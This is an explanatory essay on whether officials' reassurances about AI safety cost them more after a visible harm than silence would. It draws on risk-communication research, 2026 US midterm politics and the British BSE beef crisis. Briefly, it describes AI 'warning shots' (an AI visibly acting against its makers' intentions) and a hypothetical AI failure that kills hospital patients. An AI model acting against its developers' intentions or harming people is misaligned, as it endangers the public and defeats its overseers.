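# The political risk of complacency about AI: how public reassurance can backfire after a visible harm

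## What does it mean to say that reassurance about AI can backfire?

Public reassurance is a statement by someone in authority that a technology is safe or that its risks are under control. Ministers and company heads made such statements about nuclear power and food long before anyone made them about artificial intelligence (AI), and advisers on risk communication have long argued that they can backfire. The political version of the argument is that a leader who tells the public a technology will be fine ends up worse off after a visible harm than if he had kept quiet. The argument became topical in the United States in 2026, when President Donald Trump dismissed AI risk between a widely reported AI incident in July and the congressional elections in November. His dismissals made the headline of the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's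 dismissals* (2026).

Reassurance can backfire immediately or after a delay. *Crisis Communication I* (Sandman and Lanard, 2004), a handout for officials, observes that people who are unsure how worried to be often become more alarmed when officials sound too soothing. This effect needs no disaster. The handout also warns that officials can lose credibility later "if the truth turns out more serious than predicted". The political argument about AI concerns this delayed effect. A companion handout, *How to Reassure Without Over-Reassuring* (Sandman, 2004), describes it more narrowly, as what happens when people find out that an official withheld alarming information and never trust that official again. Both handouts give practitioners' advice and report no experiment.

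### The terms

Suppose a governor vouches for an AI program that sorts emergency-room patients by urgency in her state's hospitals. If she says "it won't make a dangerous mistake", she is giving a categorical reassurance, one with no conditions. To give a conditional reassurance, she would explain what her claim depends on, what is uncertain and what she will do if it proves wrong. She might say that the program matched the nurses in six months of trials, that nobody has tested it much on children, and that the hospitals will switch it off if the error rate passes a set limit.

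A visible harm is one that the public hears about, understands and connects with the technology. If the program sends home a man who is having a heart attack, and the evening news explains how, the harm is visible. If it makes every tenth patient wait an extra twenty minutes, the total damage may be greater, but people outside the hospital may never notice. The July 2026 incident involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, may be a real example. By September, it had "already rattled" Washington, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Writers on AI safety use a related term, "warning shot". *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly acts against its makers' intentions and humanity survives. Visible harm is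 a broader idea because a program that does exactly what its owner wants can also hurt people in public.

Salience is how much people think about an issue, as distinct from what they think of it. People can dislike AI and still hardly think about it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, Chris McGuire cites figures of 46 percent of voters with negative views of AI and 26 percent with positive ones, and adds that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans.

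Backlash happens when public opinion, votes or law turn against a technology or those who promoted it. A small example is a town voting to keep out a data center, one of the large computer buildings that AI runs on.

Complacency is a looser word. It means treating a risk as though it needed no more attention than it already gets, and critics use it for three kinds of conduct. The governor may sincerely believe that the program is safe, and if she is wrong, voters can fault her judgment. She may hide an internal review that frightened her and play the danger down, and then voters can fault her for dishonesty, the offense Sandman had in mind. Or she may say nothing about safety and order no tests. In that case she gave no reassurance, so whatever happens to her afterwards can't be a penalty for reassuring people.

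Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone sincerely believes a message or just finds it convenient. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Within fifteen months, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. His conduct is consistent with him coming to think either that the risk was smaller or that talk of regulation was no longer useful.

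### Two predictions of a backlash

Darrell M. West made the prediction early, in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). He wrote the essay in May 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI rules, and just after Altman had returned to Congress to say, in West's paraphrase, that everything was fine in his sector. The essay describes a cycle in which promoters advertise the benefits of a new tool, problems pile up, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with rules. West writes that political figures who dismiss the concerns "risk losing credibility".

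Most of West's evidence supports the claim that harm and distrust lead to demands for regulation. He cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, and he notes that these concerns cross party lines. For the claim about politicians' credibility, he appeals only generally to the history of cars, television and the internet, and names no politician who lost credibility by dismissing a danger.

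McGuire makes a bolder prediction about timing. He expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because the capabilities of the best models have been doubling about every four months. Eight more doublings would make them roughly 250 times as capable by then, and he thinks the disruption will affect many voters personally. He argues that the longer Washington defers serious policy, the more pressure builds, and the more likely the eventual law is to be "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis" that protects people poorly and still damages American competitiveness.

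The two essays share a title phrase and sound alike, but West and McGuire attribute the political trouble to different causes. In West's essay, politicians get into trouble for what they say, while in McGuire's they get into trouble for doing nothing. McGuire's forecast of a backlash therefore doesn't depend on reassurance, and it would also apply to a government that regularly warned about AI but passed no law.

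### Five links in a chain

The claim that reassurance itself adds to the damage needs five things to happen in order:

1. A harm becomes visible.
2. People blame AI for it.
3. They recall the reassurance.
4. They punish the speaker more than they would have punished silence.
5. The punishment shows in votes or in law.

Unless people recall the reassurance and punish more harshly because of it, the chain supports only the weaker and much easier claim that harm causes backlash. The full chain is harder to satisfy. If each link held seven times in ten, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in six.

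A harm stays invisible if it is spread thinly, if it is too technical to explain, or if other news crowds it out. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harms and near-harms in which an AI system allegedly played a part. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, an average of about five reports per incident, with a range of one to 58. Most of these incidents were in the news only briefly, and the database excludes harms that no journalist covered.

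People can fail to blame AI for a harm it caused, even when everyone sees the damage. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI-caused failure that kills people in several hospitals. The first national reports describe a power outage, one hospital suspects a bad firmware update, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the true cause. Interested parties can also shift blame on purpose. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for defense. Both cases are thought experiments, so they show how people could fail to blame AI, but not how often they would.

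Voters fail to recall a reassurance when it was vague, when years have passed, or when so many people said the same thing that voters don't associate it with anyone in particular. Opponents can remind them through advertising, which can also show a two-year-old quotation to voters who never heard it. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats put $4 million into advertisements about AI against Republican incumbents in key House races in late October 2026. Recall therefore depends partly on campaign strategy, and a politician whose opponent said the same reassuring things has less to fear.

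The strong claim depends on voters punishing a leader more for having reassured them. It fails if voters forgive an honest mistake, if party loyalty settles their vote anyway, or if they would have been just as angry with a leader who said nothing. Having someone to blame may not make punishment much more likely. Richards and colleagues found that an identifiable culprit did not bring more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown makers set off the strongest demands for new law. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response, meaning a public acknowledgment from whoever built or ran the system. That figure counts companies' replies, so it is weak evidence of how voters treat politicians. It is also low partly because the editors only began tagging responses in 2023.

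Anger may also never affect how people vote or what laws pass. The next election may be years away, both candidates may hold the same view of AI, or other issues may matter more to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that after the November 2026 elections the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at one percent. Mills also reported that the same respondents put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

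### The reassurance penalty

The reassurance penalty is the political loss a politician suffers after a harm for having reassured the public, on top of the loss from the harm itself. Measuring it requires comparing a politician who reassured the public with one who stayed silent and faced the same harm. The table shows the percentage of voters who support the governor, using invented numbers.

| | No harm | Harm | Difference |
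| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She reassured | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| She stayed silent (version A) | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| She stayed silent (version B) | 50 | 43 | 7 |

A reporter who followed the reassuring governor would see her support drop from 50 to 38 and would probably blame her broken promise. In version A, that is wrong. Her support would have fallen to 38 even if she had stayed silent, so the penalty for the promise is zero. In version B, silence would have left her at 43, so the penalty is five points, and she would have lost the other seven anyway. The reporter sees the same twelve-point fall in both versions. They differ only in how much support she would have had if she had stayed silent, which nobody can observe for a governor who spoke.

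The size of the fall can mislead in another way. Suppose the governor's promise had reassured people and raised her support to 54 before the accident, and that her support then fell to 43, the same level silence would have left her at in version B. She would have lost eleven points, while a silent governor would have lost seven, but the extra four points were ones the promise had added. Because she ended no worse off than if she had stayed silent, the relevant comparison is between levels of support after the harm.

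To estimate what would have happened without the reassurance, researchers can look at a comparison group, usually other politicians who kept quiet. But politicians who reassure are more often in office, and they may have more friends in the industry, so the two groups could have fared differently anyway. AI was also unpopular well before the July 2026 incident. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that if AI were a candidate it "would be losing in a landslide". Some of the hostility that followed the incident would therefore have come even without the incident or anyone's reassurance.

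### American elections and AI law

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, according to USAFacts' *Midterm election definition*. The 2026 midterms took place on November 3. The president is not on the ballot, so voters who are angry with him can only punish his party, and they usually do. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Midterm elections* reports that the president's party has lost seats in Congress at all but three midterms since 1934, and AI was not an issue at most of them. One would therefore have predicted a loss in 2026 without knowing anything Trump had said about AI.

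A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but, as USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* notes, may not give money directly to a candidate's campaign. The AI industry has super PACs of its own. Mills reported that Leading the Future, a network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million at its launch in August 2025, and that its groups supported candidates of both parties.

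A ballot measure puts a law or a question directly to voters. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure* notes that states and localities have them but the federal government does not. They let people act against a technology without opposing any politician, as local voters did in November 2026 when opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests.

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law, including state laws on AI, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, in which the text of a federal law explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration then tried other routes: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state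 AI laws in court, a legislative framework in March 2026, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, now wants "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal law would remain in force.

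Federal preemption affects the last step, where public anger leads to legislation. Angry voters in one state can get their legislature to pass a law, but a federal statute can override it. If the federal statute set only a minimum standard, states with the angriest voters could keep their stricter rules.

### Who loses

Backlash can hurt the politician who spoke, the politician's party, the industry or the technology, and it can hurt one without hurting the others. A governor in a safe seat may keep her job while her party loses the legislature. In November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. These were setbacks for Republicans and for the AI industry, but neither shows that a particular statement hurt any individual politician.

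Even if no incumbent loses office, the industry can suffer through law, because a frightened legislature may regulate every company, including those that warned of the danger. The technology also suffers if people stop using it. West argues that adoption depends partly on public trust, so distrust slows adoption and adds to calls for oversight. After reading about the heart-attack patient, a hospital's managers may drop its own sorting program, which comes from a different maker and may be better, even though neither the hospital nor the maker ever promised that it was safe.

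## Why might a failed reassurance cost more than silence?

Psychologists and risk-communication advisers have proposed several reasons why a politician might lose more support after a harm if she had told voters it wouldn't happen. Most of the supporting experiments concern nuclear plants, food, vaccines or small sums of money, and they rarely compare someone who promised safety with someone who said nothing.

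### Trust asymmetry

Trust asymmetry, named by the psychologist Paul Slovic, is the finding that bad news lowers trust more than good news of similar weight raises it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described a study in which about a hundred people read 45 hypothetical news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, such as that the plant kept good records or that its records were poor. Participants rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, on a scale of up to seven points in either direction. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed all the ratings in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good items raised it by 3.07.

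Among the bad items, a serious accident that the plant brought under control did comparatively little damage, while a cover-up, drunk employees and falsified records did the most. None of the 45 items described a manager who had promised safety and then had an accident.

Taken at face value, these averages count against a reassurance penalty. Suppose a reassurance counts as an average piece of good news, a harm counts as an average piece of bad news, and the two effects add up. A politician who reassures gains 3.07 points, then loses 4.73, and ends 1.66 points below where she started. A politician who stays silent ends 4.73 points down. Trust asymmetry explains why it is hard to make up for a harm afterwards, which supports the weaker claim that harm causes backlash. The stronger claim, that a failed reassurance is worse than silence, requires the reassurance to increase the damage from the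 harm by more than it had gained. Slovic's participants rated each item separately, so we can't tell from their answers whether that happens.

Other researchers suspected that bad news is stronger than good news mainly when it confirms what people already think. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. After either good or bad news, people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than other people did. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also found bad news more informative than good news.

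In a neater test, Eiser and White wrote descriptions of six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. The bad events had a larger effect on trust than the good ones for nuclear power, but a smaller effect for pharmaceuticals.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the British public opposed. Overall, bad events again had more influence than good ones. People who were clearly for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit their existing view, but bad events still had more influence on people in the middle.

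The effect on trust also depends on the kind of news. Eiser and White distinguished policies, such as careful staff training, from single events, such as an accident. In a follow-up experiment, on a scale from −3 to +3, good policies raised trust in nuclear managers by 1.69 points, while good events raised it by only 0.83. Bad policies and bad events lowered it by similar amounts, 1.68 and 1.55 points. If the same holds for politicians, a governor would gain more trust by requiring hospitals to test their AI programs than by announcing that one program had passed a test.

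AI is more like the nuclear power in this research than the medicines, because more Americans view it negatively than positively. Bad news about AI should therefore weigh heavily with most voters, whatever politicians have said. Politicians also have less trust to lose than many other speakers. In two postal surveys, one on mobile phones and one on redeveloping previously used land, Eiser and White found that people trusted scientists and medical professionals more than they trusted government or business.

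### Wrongly judging something safe

Eiser and White also ran an experiment closer to a failed reassurance. They took its categories from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint light or sound is there. Someone judging whether a situation is dangerous can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Manager judged it dangerous | Manager judged it safe |
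| --- | --- | --- |
| There was a danger | Hit | Miss |
| There was no danger | False alarm | All clear |

A politician whose reassurance fails has made a miss, which means treating a real danger as safe. In one study, about sixty participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant. The events covered each of four outcomes (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct all-clear) twice, once with managers who were open about it and once with managers who were not. Participants rated how each event would change their trust in the managers.

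Managers who judged a situation dangerous gained an average of 0.37 points of trust, whether they were right or wrong, while those who judged it safe lost trust. Being right made no significant difference overall. Managers who openly admitted a false alarm gained more trust than those who openly reported a real danger. White and Eiser (2006) reported the same pattern across two experiments in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*.

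This is good evidence that people forgive a mistaken warning more easily than a mistaken all-clear, and it suggests that a politician who is unsure about AI is safer giving a warning than a reassurance. But the experiment compared reassurance with warning, and measuring the reassurance penalty requires comparing reassurance with silence. In the open miss, for example, managers admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a storage tank, which had then leaked poison. No participant read about an identical leak at a plant whose managers had never made a judgment. People may also have been angry because the managers neglected the tank, and a politician can neglect a danger without reassuring anyone.

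Two further points limit how far the result applies to politicians. Participants judged only one event at a time. People may tolerate one false alarm but lose patience after several, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, which Eiser and White mention. In a later study, Eiser and White found that when one doctor wrongly judged something safe, trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less. If politicians are like doctors here, a failed reassurance would also slightly reduce trust in the speaker's rivals. Elections depend on the gap between candidates, so the speaker would lose fewer votes than the drop in trust in her suggests.

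### Betrayal aversion

Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, on top of any dislike of the loss itself. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff introduced the idea in a 2003 study of safety products. In the study's best-known question, as summarized in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), participants chose between two identical cars with different airbags. With the first airbag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2 percent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have lived.

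The second car is almost twice as safe, with a total risk of 1.01 percent compared with 2 percent for the first, but more than two-thirds of participants chose the first. When Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between the same two risks without mentioning an airbag that could kill, they chose the smaller one. Many people were evidently willing to nearly double their risk of death to avoid any chance of being killed by a device meant to protect them.

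Koehler and Gershoff also found that betrayal by people depends on whether the offender had a duty to protect. Participants saw treason as a worse betrayal by an army officer than by an orchestra conductor. People are also likely to want harsher punishment for a day care worker who abuses a child, because parents trusted that worker to keep the child safe.

The head of an AI company who sells a program as safe is in much the same position as the airbag's maker. A politician's position is different because she has a duty to protect the public whether or not she says anything about AI, so a victim could feel just as betrayed by a governor who said nothing. Her reassurance adds to the betrayal only if people relied on it. If a patient went to a hospital because the governor had vouched for the AI program it used, he has a grievance that he wouldn't have had against a silent governor.

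*Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reported five studies of conditions that weaken the effect. People chose the safer product more often when something dampened their emotional response, such as when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action or when they were choosing for someone else. Both findings are about products, but they suggest opposite things about politicians. If voters treat a reassurance as an action and silence as an omission, they should resent the reassurance more. But most voters who hear about an AI harm won't be its victims, so their sense of betrayal may be weak.

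Betrayal aversion is also far from universal. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found in six countries that people are less willing to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person than when it depends on chance. Aimone and colleagues measured this difference for each of 56 students in a laboratory test. Each student stated how likely a good outcome had to be before they would risk money, once when a partner would decide the outcome and once when a random draw would. Of the students, 44.6 percent demanded better odds from the partner, 32.1 percent demanded better odds from the random draw, and 23.2 percent treated the two alike. On average, the probability students required was about four percentage points higher when a partner decided.

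*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a larger experiment with 888 American residents, surveyed in March 2021, early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. More than a third were averse to betrayal. Acceptance of a vaccine fell by 8 to 26 percent depending on who would be responsible for the betrayal, with the largest drop when it was scientists or the government. A persuasive message that otherwise worked did not reduce the aversion to betrayal.

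Solid experimental evidence shows that people dislike the prospect of betrayal. But apart from the questions about officers and day care workers, these experiments measure how reluctant people are to take a risk before anything has gone wrong. They don't test whether people would vote against an official who had vouched for a product that then hurt someone.

### Signal value and social amplification

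In a 1987 article, Slovic argued that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an accident will disturb the public. A train crash can kill many people without changing how anyone thinks about trains, because people feel they understand them. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause much more alarm if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. Slovic called this an accident's signal value.

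Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, expanded the idea to explain why some risks that experts consider minor have large effects on society. They argue that news of an event passes through scientists, journalists, cultural groups and circles of friends, each of which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People then act on the version that reaches them, for example by refusing to buy a product or demanding a new law. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, describes the further consequences as ripples that can spread far beyond the original event.

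The 1988 paper sets out a framework, not an experiment. Burns, Slovic and Kasperson provided some statistical support by fitting models to a database of hazards. The public's response appeared to depend on whether people blamed the event on incompetent managers and whether they saw it as a signal of future risk. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests how a reassurance could make a harm worse for the person who gave it, since a broken promise can make an accident look like proof of incompetence.

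Consider again the governor whose hospitals use an AI program to sort emergency patients, with some invented numbers. A voter starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that she doesn't understand the program. She then says that it won't make a dangerous mistake. The voter reasons that if she understands the program, such a mistake has only a 5 percent chance of happening this year, and that if she doesn't, the chance is 50 percent. Then the mistake happens. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the chance that she doesn't understand the program is now

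(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.71.

The voter's doubt has risen from 20 percent to 71 percent. Suppose she had instead warned that a dangerous mistake was quite possible, so that the voter put the chance at 40 percent if she understood the program and still at 50 percent if she didn't. The same mistake would have raised his doubt only to 24 percent. If she had said nothing, he would have had no prediction of hers to check against events, so he might have learned little about her from the mistake.

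This seems the best argument for a reassurance penalty, because it explains why the same harm would hurt a politician who offered reassurance more than a colleague who stayed silent, and why a categorical reassurance should be riskier than a conditional one. The argument depends on the voter taking the statement as a real prediction. If he assumes that all politicians say such things and mean nothing by them, he learns nothing new about this one when the reassurance fails.

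People should see a harmful AI failure as a warning of further harm, since AI is unfamiliar and few people can say why a given system failed. But voters would see much of that warning without any help from politicians, and officials or companies can weaken it by blaming something other than AI.

### Admitting bad news, and Sandman's case against over-reassurance

Crisis-communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organization announces its own bad news before a journalist or rival does. In a 2005 experiment by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants found an organization more credible when it disclosed its crisis itself.

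Eiser and White's nuclear experiment fits this result. Trust fell heavily only when managers had wrongly judged a situation safe and then kept quiet about the mistake. It fell much less when they admitted the mistake, even though poison had leaked. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found something similar when they asked 393 student nurses about risks at work. A lack of open communication lowered the nurses' trust in managers more than open communication raised it.

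Honesty after a harm may therefore matter more for a politician than having been right beforehand. Reassurance could then do damage indirectly. A governor who has said "it won't happen" must contradict herself to admit that it did, so she has a motive to delay or to blame something other than AI. If she does so and reporters find out, voters will punish her for hiding the truth. A governor who had said nothing would have found it easier to be candid. None of these experiments tested whether a past reassurance makes officials less honest.

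Peter Sandman, the adviser whose handouts warn officials against over-reassurance, bases his case mainly on long experience with crises. He compares an uncertain public to someone on a seesaw who tends to take whichever seat the official leaves empty, so a soothing official can cause alarm. He advises officials to take the worried seat more often, by acknowledging what could go wrong and letting the public do some of the reassuring. He also thinks people who have heard about the uncertainty will cope better if the news gets worse.

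One example of this kind of evidence comes from a 2011 exchange in a safety trade magazine (ISHN, 2011). A risk communicator, apparently Sandman, was discussing officials who told people to avoid cucumbers, lettuce and tomatoes when the real danger was sprouts. His "best guess" was that a different message would have made people just as cautious and better prepared to hear later about the sprouts. The guess is sensible, but nobody can check it because the public never heard the other message. The case also involves an overconfident warning rather than a reassurance, so it supports a general rule against overconfidence.

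Practitioners' experience is also skewed towards failed reassurances. Officials whose reassurances fail become case studies, as British ministers did when they vouched for beef, while officials whose reassurances prove correct are soon forgotten. An adviser who learns mainly from crises may therefore be right that the failures did damage but overestimate how often reassuring the public is a mistake.

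### Would partisans care, and would anyone remember?

People can feel betrayed only by someone they trusted. The people most likely to trust a politician's reassurance about AI are her own supporters, who also have the strongest motive to excuse her if it proves wrong. They can say that the harm was minor, that the company lied to her, or that the other party would have done worse. Her opponents never believed her, so the failed reassurance may only confirm what they already thought.

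Research on trust gives some reason to expect this. Cvetkovich and colleagues found that people's existing trust or distrust persisted through both good and bad news. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opinion had turned only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones.

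A failed reassurance may hurt some speakers more than others, depending on why people trusted them. According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, a 2013 review, the psychologists Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist distinguish trust based on shared values, which is resilient, from confidence based on performance, which is fragile. Partisans presumably trust their party's leaders mostly because they share their values, while customers of an AI company are more likely to have confidence in its record. If so, a broken promise could hurt the company's chief executive more than a president who made the same promise.

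That leaves undecided voters, the group for whom Poortinga and Pidgeon still found that bad news outweighed good. Suppose that a fifth of voters have no firm view of AI or of the candidate, and that a broken promise turns one in ten of them against her. She loses two percent of the electorate, enough to decide a close race but not to change the result in a safe seat. Election researchers have studied how voters treat leaders who played down real disasters, which is better evidence than extrapolating from surveys about food.

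A more basic problem is that voters may not remember the reassurance. Participants in these experiments usually learn what a manager did and how it turned out within a sentence or two, while voters may have months to forget. If an opponent's advertisement reminds them, they hear it from someone with an obvious reason to make the speaker look bad. A reassurance that nobody recalls can't make anyone feel betrayed or serve as evidence that the speaker is incompetent. Trust asymmetry and social amplification would still apply, because both require only the harm.

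### Recent experiments

No experiment published from 2020 to 2026 appears to have given people a reassurance about AI, shown them that it had failed, and compared their reaction with that of people who heard no reassurance. The closest recent experiments are about vaccines.

*Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants saw one of several opening messages about a new vaccine, followed by negative information about its side effects. Some opening messages raised objections to the vaccine and answered them, while others gave only one side. Participants considering a vaccine against a new and severe disease were more willing to take it after reading about side effects, and less anxious about them, than participants considering other vaccines. People may tolerate bad news about a technology when they think they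 badly need it, so a harm from an AI program that finds cancers could damage its promoters less than an equal harm from one that writes advertisements.

Still, listing possible side effects is different from breaking a promise, and the participants were deciding about a vaccine rather than judging a politician. An experiment to settle the matter for AI would not be hard to design. Researchers would randomly assign voters to read one of three profiles of the same fictional governor. In the first, she says that an AI program won't make a dangerous mistake; in the second, she says what its safety depends on; and in the third, she says nothing about it. A few weeks later, every voter would read the same report of a patient whom the program had harmed, and say whether they would vote for her. The reassurance penalty would be the difference in support between the first group and the third. Reminding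 half of each group what she had said would show how much of the penalty depends on memory, and recording each voter's party would show which party's voters are more likely to excuse her.

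## What happened after British ministers said that beef was safe?

From the late 1980s until 1996, British ministers told the public that beef was safe. Then, on March 20, 1996, they announced that it had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. Nobody can measure the reassurance penalty directly, because we can't observe what would have happened if ministers had kept quiet. But a public inquiry later examined the government's files and questioned the people involved, so this is the best documented failure of official reassurance.

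### From the first sick cows to the burger

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal disease that leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes. Newspapers called it mad cow disease because infected animals stagger and become nervous or aggressive. Government veterinary scientists recognized it as a new disease in November 1986. By the end of 1987 one of them, John Wilesmith, had traced it to meat-and-bone meal, a feed supplement made from animal remains. In July 1988 the government banned farmers from giving their cows feed made from cattle or sheep.

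It was harder to tell whether people could catch BSE. The disease resembled scrapie, which British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that it harmed people who ate lamb. It also resembled Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human illness. In 1988 ministers asked a working party of four scientists, chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, for advice. The scientists first told them to destroy cattle with symptoms, which farmers could still sell for food, and the government began doing so that August. In their February 1989 report, the scientists judged that the risk to people was remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

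In November 1989 the government went further than the working party had advised and banned the brain, spinal cord and several other organs of cattle from human food. These were the parts most likely to carry the infection.

In May 1990, a Siamese cat in Bristol was found to have died of a disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so BSE might be able to infect species that scrapie could not. Some local authorities took beef off school menus. On May 16 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras at a boat show in Suffolk. She turned away, and he ate some himself. The same day, the government's chief medical officer said that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef.

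Gummer's colleagues had recently seen the damage a warning could do. In December 1988 Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, said that most of the country's egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales fell by 60 percent within weeks, and she resigned after a fortnight. The infection was real, although she had exaggerated how far it had spread. Participants in Eiser and White's nuclear experiment readily forgave a false alarm, but an industry that loses customers because of a warning will be much less forgiving than the public, and it has easier access to ministers.

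### How "remote" became "safe"

The Southwood working party told ministers that the risk to people was remote. This estimate assumed that BSE would behave like scrapie, and the working party warned of what would follow if it didn't. None of its four scientists specialized in this family of diseases, and they had very little data. Ministers and officials went on quoting the estimate for years, usually without the assumption or the warning, even after the cat had given them a reason to doubt it.

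Ministers also relied heavily on the phrase "no evidence". In December 1995 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to people. He was right, but this was much weaker reassurance than it seemed, because diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to produce symptoms. Doctors saw nothing unusual in 1990, but they would have seen the same if beef had been infecting people in the late 1980s.

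A third change concerned what "safe" depended on. After November 1989, the best reason to think beef was safe was that slaughterhouses were removing the dangerous organs. A minister giving a conditional reassurance could have said that beef was safe as long as slaughterhouses took out the brain and spinal cord, that inspectors were checking, and that he would publish what they found. In 1995, inspectors on unannounced visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, gave a categorical reassurance that lasted less than four months, saying on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale.

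Ministers found the precautions awkward to explain, because if beef was safe, it was hard to see why the brains had to be removed. Officials tended to present the offal ban as a precaution that wasn't strictly necessary. The inquiry later found that enforcement was less rigorous because it was widely believed that people were not at risk. Slaughterhouse workers had little reason to cut carefully around a spinal cord they thought was harmless.

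Reassurance may therefore have made the harm larger, which is a different problem from the reassurance penalty and arguably a worse one. The size of this effect is uncertain and could be modest. In 1996 Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that people had eaten about 446,000 infected cattle before the offal ban and about 283,000 between the ban and the end of 1995. Slaughterhouses had removed most of the dangerous tissue from the second group. Much of the harm was therefore probably done before Gummer's public appearance with the burger.

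### What the announcement cost

On March 20, 1996, Dorrell himself announced that doctors had identified ten cases of a new variant of CJD in unusually young patients, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. Some early forecasts of deaths were in the hundreds of thousands, and because the disease takes so long to appear, families could not know for years whether those forecasts were right.

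A week later the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide. In the first twelve weeks exporters lost sales of about 60,000 tonnes, worth £130 million, according to a government estimate in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. The estimate assumes that exports would otherwise have followed the pattern of 1995. The European Union eased the ban for Northern Ireland in June 1998 and for the rest of the United Kingdom in August 1999.

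British households were buying 19 percent less beef six months after the announcement. Their purchases fell from 19,561 tonnes in the four weeks to March 10, 1996, just before the announcement, to 15,893 tonnes in the four weeks to September 22, according to survey figures that a minister gave in Hansard (1996). *BSE crisis cost £1bn in first year* (Tasker, 1998) reported a larger drop of 36 percent in demand for British beef and beef products over the first year, citing a government-commissioned study. The household survey left out restaurants, canteens and foreign buyers, which may explain the difference.

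The same study put the net loss to the British economy in the first year at between £740 million and £980 million. Forecasters had predicted up to 46,000 lost jobs, but no more than 1,000 were lost, partly because shoppers, shops and manufacturers switched to other meat. Farmers and meat companies also received large subsidies, which reduced an £806 million loss in beef sales to a loss of £81 million.

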